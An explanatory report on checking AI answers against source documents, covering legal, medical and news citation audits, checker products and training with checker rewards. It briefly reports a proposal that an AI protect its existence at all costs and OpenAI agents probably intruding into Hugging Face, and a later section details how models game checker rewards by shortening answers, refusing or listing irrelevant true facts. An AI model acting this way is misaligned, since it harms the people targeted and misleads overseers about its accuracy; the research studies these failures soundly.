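Whoever chooses the corpus may also have an interest in the verdicts. If an airline checks its chatbot only against its own policies, any answer that matches them will pass, even if it states a rule that the law doesn't allow. If a few large developers chose the corpora for everyone, they would have considerable influence over what people read. According to research that Shi and colleagues cite, a few users came to dominate the editing of some smaller language editions of Wikipedia, and misinformation persisted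 there.

Asking the public what to include helps only partly. He and colleagues describe an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for Anthropic's models. The participants submitted more than 1,100 statements, including one that the AI must protect its existence at all costs. Other proposals conflicted with each other, so the developers still had to decide what to leave out. Training involves similar choices about whose preferences count. One advantage of a corpus is that the operator can publish it, so outsiders can see exactly which documents the checker uses.

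### When the model acts

A checker can only catch problems in output that passes through it. People who download a model can run it without a checker, but the effects of its training stay in the weights. Further training can undo those effects, though. Costello and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards this way.

A more basic difficulty is that models increasingly work as agents that send messages, run programs and spend money. A command to delete a folder is neither true nor false, so a reference document can't support or contradict it. A checker could confirm the agent's later report that it had deleted the folder, but the user would already have lost the files.

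The useful check on an agent's action is whether the agent has permission to take it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that compares each proposed use of a software tool with a reviewed policy, trusted records and the agent's past actions. If a customer-service agent tried to refund $400, such a system could look up the order, confirm that the customer paid at least $400, and make sure that the agent had not already refunded it.

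The guarantees in *LEANGUARD* depend on the written policy and the trusted records. If the records show the wrong price, the system may approve the wrong refund. If the rules cover refunds but not emails, the agent may be able to email a customer's file to a stranger. People can write a fairly complete list of what a refund agent may do, but not one for an agent that writes and runs its own programs. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in is an action, so a checker has no claim to compare with a document.

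### Whether good training makes checking unnecessary

Better training wouldn't remove the need for a checker, because prices, laws and medical advice change after training ends, and models can fail to learn even about earlier changes. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models about 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models wrongly classed between 82% and 88% of the papers as not retracted. When they recognised a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason.

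Thelwall's models had no web access and were given only each paper's title and abstract. They often answered that the text showed no sign of a retraction, so their training may have included information about retractions that they didn't use. Larger models might also do better. But a checker could look the papers up in Retraction Watch, the retraction database that Shi and colleagues used, and get a more reliable answer than any of these models gave from memory.

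A model also can't have learned from documents outside its training data, such as a hospital's staff rota or a customer's contract. Developers could train models to search for current and private documents before answering. This would prevent many errors, but as with RAG, the model might still ignore what it finds. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that alignment reduces the need for outside checks but can't eliminate it, because training makes bad answers less likely but doesn't compare any particular answer with evidence.

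Training a model to answer safely doesn't necessarily teach it to recognise unsafe answers, so developers can't assume that a well-behaved model will notice its own mistakes. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) reports tests on two small DeepSeek models before and after safety training. Both became better at resisting prompts designed to get harmful answers, but one became steadily worse at judging whether answers were safe, and the other stayed close to chance.

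Even if a model never made a mistake, its users couldn't easily know that. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) examined eleven benchmarks and found that none scored whether a model's output helps people verify it, for example by citing sources or signalling uncertainty. People often need this help. An accountant who relies on a chatbot's tax advice may have to show the tax office which rule allowed a deduction, however accurate the chatbot has been for other clients.

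## How source checking performs in practice

People use documents to support or check AI answers in three ways. Some products search a collection and write their answers from what they find, usually with citations. Some companies run a separate checker over answers a model has already written. Some readers open an answer's citations and check it themselves. Results for one method are weak evidence about the others. For example, a legal research product may misreport a case that a good checker would have read correctly, and a chatbot's citations may be excellent even though hardly anyone opens them.

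### Products that answer from retrieved sources

LexisNexis, which sells legal databases, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its assistant Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that product and two from its main competitor, Thomson Reuters. They wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Another 70 concerned law that had changed or differs between courts, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise.

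They asked the products the questions in spring 2024 and judged every answer by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it, and as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted refusals, and correct answers without citations for their key claims, as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
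|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or wrongly sourced. All three products tested hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without any documents. The questions were deliberately difficult, so these are not the error rates a lawyer would see in everyday work, and the companies have since changed their products.

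An answer could meet the advertised promise in a narrow sense and still be useless. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. In another answer, it applied a legal test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but that case relied on one the Supreme Court had overruled. A program that only looked up the citations would have approved both answers.

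Data from Magesh and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many errors a separate source check would have caught, though their study does not give one. They assigned each hallucinated answer one or more likely causes. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a suitable document, contributed to 28% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 49% from Ask Practical Law AI and 61% from Westlaw. Other answers went wrong because the search found the wrong documents or the product relied on a ruling that did not apply. A perfect checker that caught every answer with a reasoning error and no others would have cut the hallucination rate from 33% to about 13% for Westlaw and from 17% to about 12% for Lexis+ AI.

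The 20 published examples suggest a higher share. In at least 16 of them, the cited case, rule or article contradicts the claim or does not contain it. In one, Lexis+ AI supported a rule about searching cars by citing the ruling that had overturned it. But these examples are not a random sample, and some would be difficult for a checker too. Westlaw's product wrote that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life. The ruling contains almost those words, but the judge was describing an announcement by the game's owner. A checker that looked for the most similar sentence would probably have found that one and approved the claim.

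A checker that read every document perfectly might therefore have caught from about 30% to 80% of these errors, and a real one would have caught fewer.

In some answers, Westlaw's product also stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so readers had no citation to check for some of the claims most likely to be wrong. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw's own database marks as bad law.

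Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven language models on 800 common health questions. Their automatic pipeline, SourceCheckup, checked 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support from their sources. For OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. The unsupported statements must have clustered in certain answers, because if they were spread randomly, even a three-statement answer would have a 66% chance of containing at least one.

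SourceCheckup is itself a source check, so a source check could in principle flag all of these statements. But the results do not show how many were false. Some may have been standard medical knowledge with a bad link attached, and deleting those would have made the answers worse. SourceCheckup also makes mistakes. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that SourceCheckup agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. Even if every disagreement had been a false alarm, roughly 18% of GPT-4o's statements would still have lacked support.

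The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests for news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions included whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. The reviewers did not know which assistant had written each answer (DW, 2025).

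EBU (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers from four AI assistants, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst by far, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, which the report attributes largely to poor sourcing. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%, so the overall rate overstates how often they had significant problems.

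About two thirds of the faulty answers (31 of every 45) had a serious sourcing problem, and a checker could have caught some of these. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study lists invented links and articles credited to the wrong outlet, which a program can check by looking them up. It is harder to catch an answer that presents a politician's opinion as fact, because the opinion may appear word for word in the cited article. To catch outdated answers, a checker needs current news in its corpus.

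The BBC's earlier study, from February 2025, found significant problems in more than half of the answers, so there was some improvement within the year. The October 2025 study may not have been repeated since. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still using the October figures in July 2026, by which time all four companies had newer models.

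An assistant can report its sources faithfully but still choose bad ones. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) scores source credibility and faithfulness to sources separately, using 100 claims on topics that attract misinformation. Of the four assistants tested, Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable ones more often. A checker that used the sources GPT-4o cited as its reference documents would have approved any falsehood the model copied correctly from them.

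### Checkers that run on finished answers

Microsoft and Amazon sell grounding checks that are meant only to confirm that an answer agrees with the documents the customer supplies. A hospital cannot learn from the companies' descriptions how often the verdicts will be right about its own leaflets, so it would have to label some of its answers and compare the labels with the verdicts. Amazon's separate service for checking answers against written rules shows why this is worth doing. The service failed to approve most of the correct answers in a test by its own developers, which few customers would expect from a promise of reliable checking.

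In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer questions using passages from medical guidelines. Their checker split each answer into facts, usually about seven, and searched the guidelines again for each one. It rewrote any fact it judged false, checked it again up to three times, and then rewrote the whole answer. It also treated the patient's details in the question as a source, so it did not reject a patient's age for being absent from the guidelines.

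Medical experts compared the answers before and after:

| Questions | Wrong facts caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to develop the checker | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 new ones on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a hospital's cancer specialists | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

Across the four sets, the checker improved about 41 of the 215 answers and made about 9 worse, which is a useful gain. But it caught only around half of the wrong facts on questions that weren't used to develop it, compared with 78% on those that were. A company that tests a checker on the questions used to tune it will probably also overestimate how well it works.

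The paper's abstract gives a "hallucination detection rate" of 80%, but the results table gives between 0% and 50% for hallucinations, which Vladika and colleagues count separately from other inaccuracies. These percentages are based on very few cases. In the second set, about eight of the 404 facts were hallucinations, and the checker detected about three.

The largest improvement was on the real hospital cases, where the answers also contained more errors to correct. But only one medically trained scientist judged these answers, supervised by the researcher who had written the checker's prompts. The improvement was smaller on the second set, which had a stronger procedure in which four doctors rated the answers independently and a fifth settled ties. In another test, GPT-4o graded answers to 135 questions, and all 16 models scored better after checking. Smaller models tended to gain more,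 perhaps because they made more mistakes to begin with.

### Citation checkers for lawyers and researchers

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health misinformation, points out that a citation can name a real source that supports the claim and still not be good enough for the reader's purpose. A list of citations often shows only that the sources exist.

The tools now on sale to lawyers also mainly check whether citations exist. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* describes CiteSentinel, which flags cases and statutes that may not exist. Its co-founder, Brent Britton, said the company was still working on a feature to check whether a case supports the point a lawyer cites it for. CiteCheck AI checks whether each citation exists and matches the case it names. Clearbrief shows the source documents beside the brief, which leaves more of the judgement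 to the lawyer.

Clearbrief's founder, Jackie Schafer, describes it as a rule-based tool that cannot hallucinate because it does not write new text. A rule-based tool can still miss problems that its rules do not cover. All the accounts of how well these products work come from the people who sell them.

Schafer also lists errors that are harder to spot than an invented case. A model may change one number in a citation, attribute a real case to the wrong court, or misstate what the judges decided. It can also make up facts about the client's own case. Legal databases don't cover those facts, so a checker needs the contracts, emails and witness statements as reference documents to catch these errors.

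Editing can introduce errors after the research is finished. Stephanie Gallagher, a federal judge in Maryland, ordered two partners at a law firm to explain "rampant citation issues" in several briefs, including inaccurate quotations. The lawyers said they had researched the cases in Westlaw and then used an AI system to edit the text, and that the system had introduced the errors. If so, a check of the first draft would have found nothing wrong, but an exact search for each quotation in the final version could have caught the altered wording.

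Courts continue to sanction lawyers for citing nonexistent cases, although looking up a case name is quick. One reason may be that people do not think they need the tools. When Britton asked fellow lawyers about his idea, they told him "almost unanimously" that they would not need it for their own briefs but would gladly run the other side's through it. Britton has a product to sell, but his anecdote suggests that mistakes will keep getting through if checking is optional. Peer review also misses invented citations, as it did in all the NeurIPS papers where GPTZero found them.

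Lawyers who check everything may lose much of the time that AI saved them. Schafer says briefs often contain hundreds of citations. At five minutes each, 200 citations would take nearly 17 hours. A tool that reliably cleared the easy citations would leave lawyers more time to decide whether the difficult cases support the argument, as long as they did not assume the tool had checked that too.

*CITECHECK* (2026) describes a similar tool for researchers, which retrieves likely matches for a reference and has a language model compare the details. It judged 88.9% of the references in its developers' test set correctly, 5.7 percentage points more than the best general-purpose model that had been given examples. At that rate, it would misjudge five or six references in a paper with 50, so an editor could not reject a paper on its results alone. HALLMARK's results for other tools support the same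 conclusion.

Even a perfect tool of this kind would leave a lot of work. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) compared the model's citations on orthopaedic guidelines with PubMed, the main database of medical research. Only 49.34% were correct in every detail. A small typing error counted as heavily as a wrong title, which may make the model look worse than it was. But nobody tested whether the cited studies supported the advice, so the share of citations a surgeon could rely on is probably even lower.

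### Readers who check for themselves

Citations let readers check answers themselves, but many say they rarely do. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in six countries. Among those who had seen AI-generated answers in search results, 33% said they always or often clicked the links, and 37% said they sometimes did. Half trusted the answers. Many said they were more careful about health and politics and looked for confirmation in traditional sources.

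Newer figures come from the institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which covers 27 markets. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that only 4% of all respondents always or often clicked from a chatbot to the original source. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* gives 42% from the same survey because it counts only people who use chatbots for news. About 10% of respondents do, and 42% of them is roughly 4% of everyone, so the two figures are consistent. The share also varies by country, from 26% of chatbot news users in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

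The Decoder reports that 44% of the chatbot users who clicked through did so to verify facts. Others may have wanted to read the rest of the story. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a lower estimate of how many users click through, with one in four ChatGPT users in Britain saying they did.

All these figures are self-reported. People who think they ought to check sources may overstate how often they do, and those who click a link may read only the headline. To measure checking, researchers would have to record which links people open and find out whether they notice when a source does not support the answer.

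Citations can reassure people who do not open them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a survey that links trust in AI answers to the news brands in their citations. Publishers have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible. Readers can judge a source's quality partly by a familiar name, but they have to open the article to see whether it supports the claim. If they rely on the name alone, a chatbot could gain their trust with a link to a real but irrelevant article.

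Professionals may have this problem too. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (2026), family doctors in the United States and the Netherlands described how they decided whether to rely on an answer. Some used their own knowledge or gut feeling, or asked the model further questions. Others considered the reliability and methods of the cited sources, which they said gave them a sense of security. These checks are sensible, but a doctor can recognise a good journal without discovering that the article doesn't support the model's statement. On Wu and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o, up to three statements in ten would be unsupported in this way. Interviews with a small number of doctors cannot show how often this misleads anyone.

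An experiment could test whether irrelevant citations raise trust as much as relevant ones by giving people the same answers with relevant citations, irrelevant ones, or none. If they did, companies would have a good reason to check citations before displaying them. Surveys of clicking habits cannot answer this question because they do not vary the citations.

They also don't measure how people respond to a checker's warnings. A patient who sees a warning beside "four tablets a day" might check the leaflet, or might ignore the warning because the last five were mistaken. A false alarm can also do harm directly, for example if a patient stops taking a medicine because the checker flagged correct advice. To measure these effects, researchers would have to put warnings on some true statements and some false ones, then test whether people became better at telling them apart or just trusted all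 of them less.

### Comparing the same model with and without a checker

Vladika and colleagues compared answers before and after checking in a laboratory, where experts read every answer. The product audits compare products whose models, documents and search methods all differ at once. Neither design shows whether a checker benefits a hospital's patients or a law firm's clients.

A hospital could run a field trial of source checking by randomly assigning patients to the same chatbot with or without a checker, then having doctors label a sample of the answers without knowing which group they came from. If 5% of unchecked answers and 2.5% of checked ones contained a false claim, about 900 labelled answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many hospitals could afford this. Rare errors are much more expensive to study, since detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would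 take around 47,000 answers per group.

The hospital should also record how often each group gets a usable answer, how long patients wait, and what they do next. If the checker withholds an answer about Pellorin, one patient may phone a pharmacist, and another may ask a chatbot without a checker. An error rate based only on delivered answers would be the same in both cases.

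## How training and checking work together

A developer can also run a checker on a model's practice answers before release and reward the ones that pass. The model then learns to make fewer of the errors that the checker catches. But the errors that remain are disproportionately ones the checker misses, so the same checker catches a smaller share of errors after release than you would expect from its test scores.

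### Rewarding answers that pass

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained models with an all-or-nothing reward that they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. An answer earns 1 if the checker finds nothing in it that conflicts with the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds even one conflict. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers take questions from real chatbot conversations, search the web for each one in advance, and store up to ten pages.
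2. The model in training writes several answers to each question.
3. The checker, a language model called Qwen3-32B, reads each whole answer beside the eight most relevant passages and looks for contradictions.
4. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group and makes the better answers more probable.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the rewards for that question. As in RLHF, a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point.

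This reward does not penalize claims that the stored pages never mention. The hypothetical Pellorin chatbot would lose its point for recommending four tablets a day, but not for making up a chewable version of the painkiller. The paper's abstract says the reward goes only to entirely correct answers, but the checker does not establish that an answer is entirely correct.

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared their reward with other ways of using factual feedback. They had the model imitate its most accurate answers, trained it on pairs of more and less accurate answers (direct preference optimisation), and tried a graded reward from VeriScore, a checker that extracts claims and looks for support for each one. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights:

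| Training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Imitating accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| Preference pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Graded reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to estimate how often people would prefer the tested model's answers to a rival's. The graded reward greatly lowered this score, while the all-or-nothing reward hardly changed it. The average over ten tests of chat, knowledge, reasoning and coding rose slightly, from 61.6 to 62.2. However, the researchers stopped training when the score on any of these tests fell by more than 10%, which helped limit the side effects that the tests measured.

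Much of the improvement on short questions came from admitting ignorance. The percentages for PopQA, a set of factual questions, imply these results for every 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 204 | 712 | 84 |
| After training | 180 | 268 | 552 |

The trained model gave 444 fewer wrong answers and 24 fewer right ones. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not made it less able to answer correctly. Its biographies also became shorter, mostly by losing incorrect claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

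### How models game the reward

Rewarding a model for passing a check can make it say less. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of conflicting with a document, independently of the others. An answer with 3 claims then passes 73% of the time, and one with 20 claims passes 12% of the time. If the model originally wrote both lengths equally often, 86% of the passing answers will be short. Training that favours passing answers will therefore favour short ones, even if nobody intends it to.

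In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained MiMo-7B, a small Xiaomi model, by rewarding a long answer only if a reference text supported every claim in it. They subtracted up to 0.2 points if the answer contained little information. On questions about a supplied document, the share of fully supported answers rose from 35% to 82%, but the average answer shrank from 14.2 claims to 6.2.

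Wang and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first rewarded the model when a language-model judge rated its answer more informative than the original model's, but this hardly increased the number of claims. They suspect that the judge rated the shorter answers higher because the long ones contained so many errors. The second rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original. This made the answers longer, but also the least accurate of those they compared.

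Refusing to answer is an even easier way to pass, since the all-or-nothing reward gives "I don't know" a full point. An answer with a 95% chance of being correct earns 0.95 points on average, while a refusal always earns 1. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the model answering. In one comparison, when Chen, Asai and colleagues set the strength of this penalty, β, to 0.001, the model wrote short, uninformative answers. At 0.003, its answers kept enough detail to preserve its chat quality.

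Wang and colleagues trained models on short questions by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing had a higher expected score than refusing whenever the model's chance of being right was above 10%. One version of this training cut Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions, from 71% to 5%, and its right answers from 2.7% to 0.7%.

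The refusals also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, only half the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When Wang and colleagues left this instruction out of every test prompt, the model failed to recognise any of the unanswerable questions. A hospital using such a model would need to keep the instruction in its prompt.

A model can also pass by stating correct facts that have little to do with the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe an early version of their model that answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. A claim-by-claim checker would give this answer a high score. In the extreme, a model could score well by answering every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article.

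Their remedy combines three terms in one reward. If an answer contains *T* claims, of which the checker finds support for *F*, it earns

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. *B* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to keep answers relevant. The developer chooses λ and μ. The 1 in *T* + 1 prevents division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. An answer whose only claim is correct gets 0.5 from the first term, compared with 0.91 for an answer with ten claims, all correct.

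They applied the reward to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

| Reward terms | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
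| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The judge preferred the most accurate version least often, because it added correct but less relevant statements to its answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version trained for accuracy and relevance, without the detail term, as their main model. Training on pairs of more and less accurate answers achieved almost the same accuracy, 67.8%, but the judge preferred those answers only 37.8% of the time.

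These results suggest that the graded reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* might have done much less damage to chat quality with a relevance term, which it apparently lacked. Wang and colleagues found that a graded reward gave slightly more accurate claims than an all-or-nothing one, so it isn't clear that either is better in general.

Training can also affect other skills in ways that are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues included mathematics problems in their training data. In one version, MiMo's score on a 2024 school competition rose from 49% to 67%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 62.5% to 55%. They suspect that their data were worse than the data Qwen's developers had used. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so the drop is about two problems.

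### Rewards that avoid live searches

Searching for evidence can slow training. The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check one answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds, mostly by running many steps in parallel, but the checker still occupied 32 of the 72 processors they used.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) search Wikipedia before training starts. They have the original model answer each question eight times, split the answers into claims, and look for each claim in Wikipedia. The important supported claims become a checklist for that question. They also train a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true without looking anything up. During training, an answer earns points for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for making claims the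 small model rates as true.

The checklist can reward a model for giving complete answers. If one of the eight answers about Pellorin had warned against taking it with blood thinners, and the corpus supported this, the warning could go on the checklist. Later answers that included it would then earn a higher reward. A checker that only judges the claims in an answer can't do this. But the checklist could not include a warning that the original model never wrote.

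Both parts of the reward were necessary. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and measured its FActScore, the share of claims in its biographies that Wikipedia supports, which was 46.8% before training. Rewarding only claims that the small model rated as true raised the FActScore to 69.6%, but on another test, the share of expected facts that the answers covered fell from 0.66 to 0.37. The combined reward raised the FActScore to 61.2%, with coverage at 0.68.

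Calculating the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore. (The paper reports this as a 5.4-fold reduction, but these figures give a ratio of 8.3.) The preparation took 20 hours, which is how much time the faster calculation would save over about 78 steps.

The drawback is that the model can only learn to express what it already knew. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the original model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, though checking the claims against Wikipedia should remove many of those mistakes.

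Reference answers can also supply a training reward when there are few facts to look up. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model judges a good answer to compare with the answer they were judging. Models trained on these judgements did about as well as models trained with a specially tuned reward model. A reference answer can show a suitable tone or a sensible choice of detail, which an encyclopedia can't, but someone still has to decide that the reference answer is good.

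### Why the same checker is weaker evidence afterwards

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and a checker catches 80 of these and misses 20. The developer then uses this checker as a reward in training. If training removes 60 false claims, all of which the checker would have caught, 40 remain. The checker still misses the same 20, so users see as many false claims as before training.

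| | Before training | Training removes only errors the checker catches | Training removes both kinds equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims written | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Caught after release | 80 | 20 | 32 |
| Seen by users | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Share of false claims missed | 20% | 50% | 20% |

In the middle column, training removes false claims that the checker would have caught anyway. The checker flags a quarter as many false claims as before, so a report based on its flags would show a large improvement that users do not experience. The training could still be worthwhile if the model replaced the 60 false claims with true ones, because users would then get fuller answers and the operator would have less to delete.

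Training can even increase the number of false claims users see. If it also taught the model ten new kinds of false claim that the checker overlooks, users would see 30. This is over-optimisation again, with the checker in place of the reward model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues had their checker rate answers from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the checker's bias towards certain styles.

Real training probably falls somewhere between the middle and right-hand columns. A model that learns to admit ignorance should make fewer errors of every kind, including ones the checker would miss. The improvements above also held up when researchers measured them with a checker other than the one used in training. But these experiments counted the remaining errors without testing whether a checker would miss a larger share of them. A developer could test this by having people label answers from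 before and after training, then comparing the checker's miss rate on each set.

### Keeping the checker independent

A different checker after release helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the training checker's. Suppose the second checker also misses 20 of the original 100 false claims. If its mistakes are independent of the training checker's, it should miss about 4 of the 20 that the training checker missed. If the two checkers share 12 misses, users will see 12 false claims instead of about 4.

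Language models seem to share many mistakes. If each of the eight judges in Iyengar's study had accepted half of all wrong answers, and their mistakes had been independent, at least six would have accepted the same wrong answer only 14% of the time. This happened with a third of the wrong answers. Either most of the judges were very lenient or their mistakes overlapped, and either would make it hard for a developer to combine them for safety. The judges read solutions to mathematics problems, so the overlap might differ when models compare claims with documents.

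Researchers who train models with checkers have used varying degrees of independence in their tests:

| Study | Checker in training | Checker in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 mini, for long answers |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Faster VeriScore, using Llama-3.3-70B | Original VeriScore, using other models |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | The same model, or Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search |

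In Wang and colleagues' results for the version that judged only final answers, MiMo's share of fully correct answers rose by 47 percentage points on the test graded by the checker used in training, but by only 11 and 20 points on the two graded by Gemini. We would expect this if the model had learned to satisfy that particular checker. But Qwen3-4B improved slightly more on the Gemini tests (37 and 39 points) than on the first test (35 points). The tests also used different questions, so the evidence from either model is weak.

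Changing the language model doesn't remove errors that come from the documents. If the reward and the later check both rely on Pellorin's 2021 leaflet, training will teach the model that ten days of use are safe, and any checker that reads the leaflet correctly will approve the answer. A checker using a separate corpus that included the manufacturer's 2025 notice would catch the error. But a new corpus won't help much if the same language model keeps misreading numbers, so it makes sense to change both the model and the corpus.

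The most convincing safeguard is a human audit that the developer never uses for training. In the example above, an auditor who checked 300 delivered claims should find six or seven false ones before training, and the same number afterwards if training had removed only errors the checker caught. The auditor would see no improvement, although the drop in the checker's flags would suggest there had been some. Once a developer trains on the audit's findings or uses them to choose between models, it needs a fresh sample.

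Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human validation, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. At that price, checking all 183 biographies in one of their tests would have cost $732 per model. That seems cheap compared with a training run on 72 high-end processors, although answers on less clear-cut subjects would take longer to check.

### Training answers that are easier to check

A developer can train a model to write answers that are easier to check, rather than reward it for passing a check. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025) trained models to quote Wikipedia word for word from memory. A program can confirm that a quotation matches its source exactly, so readers have less text to verify themselves.

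Their method, Quote-Tuning, measures how much of an answer appears in Wikipedia. It takes every run of 25 consecutive characters and calculates the share that the encyclopedia also contains:

quoting score = runs found in Wikipedia ÷ all runs in the answer

The model writes several answers to each question. The program picks two of similar length, one of which contains clearly more quoted text than the other. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to favour the answer with more quotation. When the two answers did not have to be similar in length, the trained model's answers became shorter.

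When asked who had won the most NBA MVP awards, the original Llama 2 model named LeBron James, with four, even though the same sentence gave Bill Russell five. After training, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six. The quoting score for this answer rose from 3.9% to 60.6%, and the average over a large set of search-engine questions rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. The method also raised the average for two somewhat newer models, from 33.0% to 43.0% for Llama 3.1 and from 30.0% to 44.9% for Gemma 2.

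The training also made answers more truthful, although its reward measured only quotation. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%, while the share of informative ones fell from 92.0% to 89.5%. Scores on four general tests fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

A high quoting score doesn't mean Wikipedia supports the answer. The phrase "is widely considered one of the greatest" is long enough to count as a quotation, whoever the sentence is about. A model could also join accurate fragments from two articles into a false statement. Zhang, Marone and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones, and long ones are more useful. Rewarding complete quoted sentences would probably help readers more.

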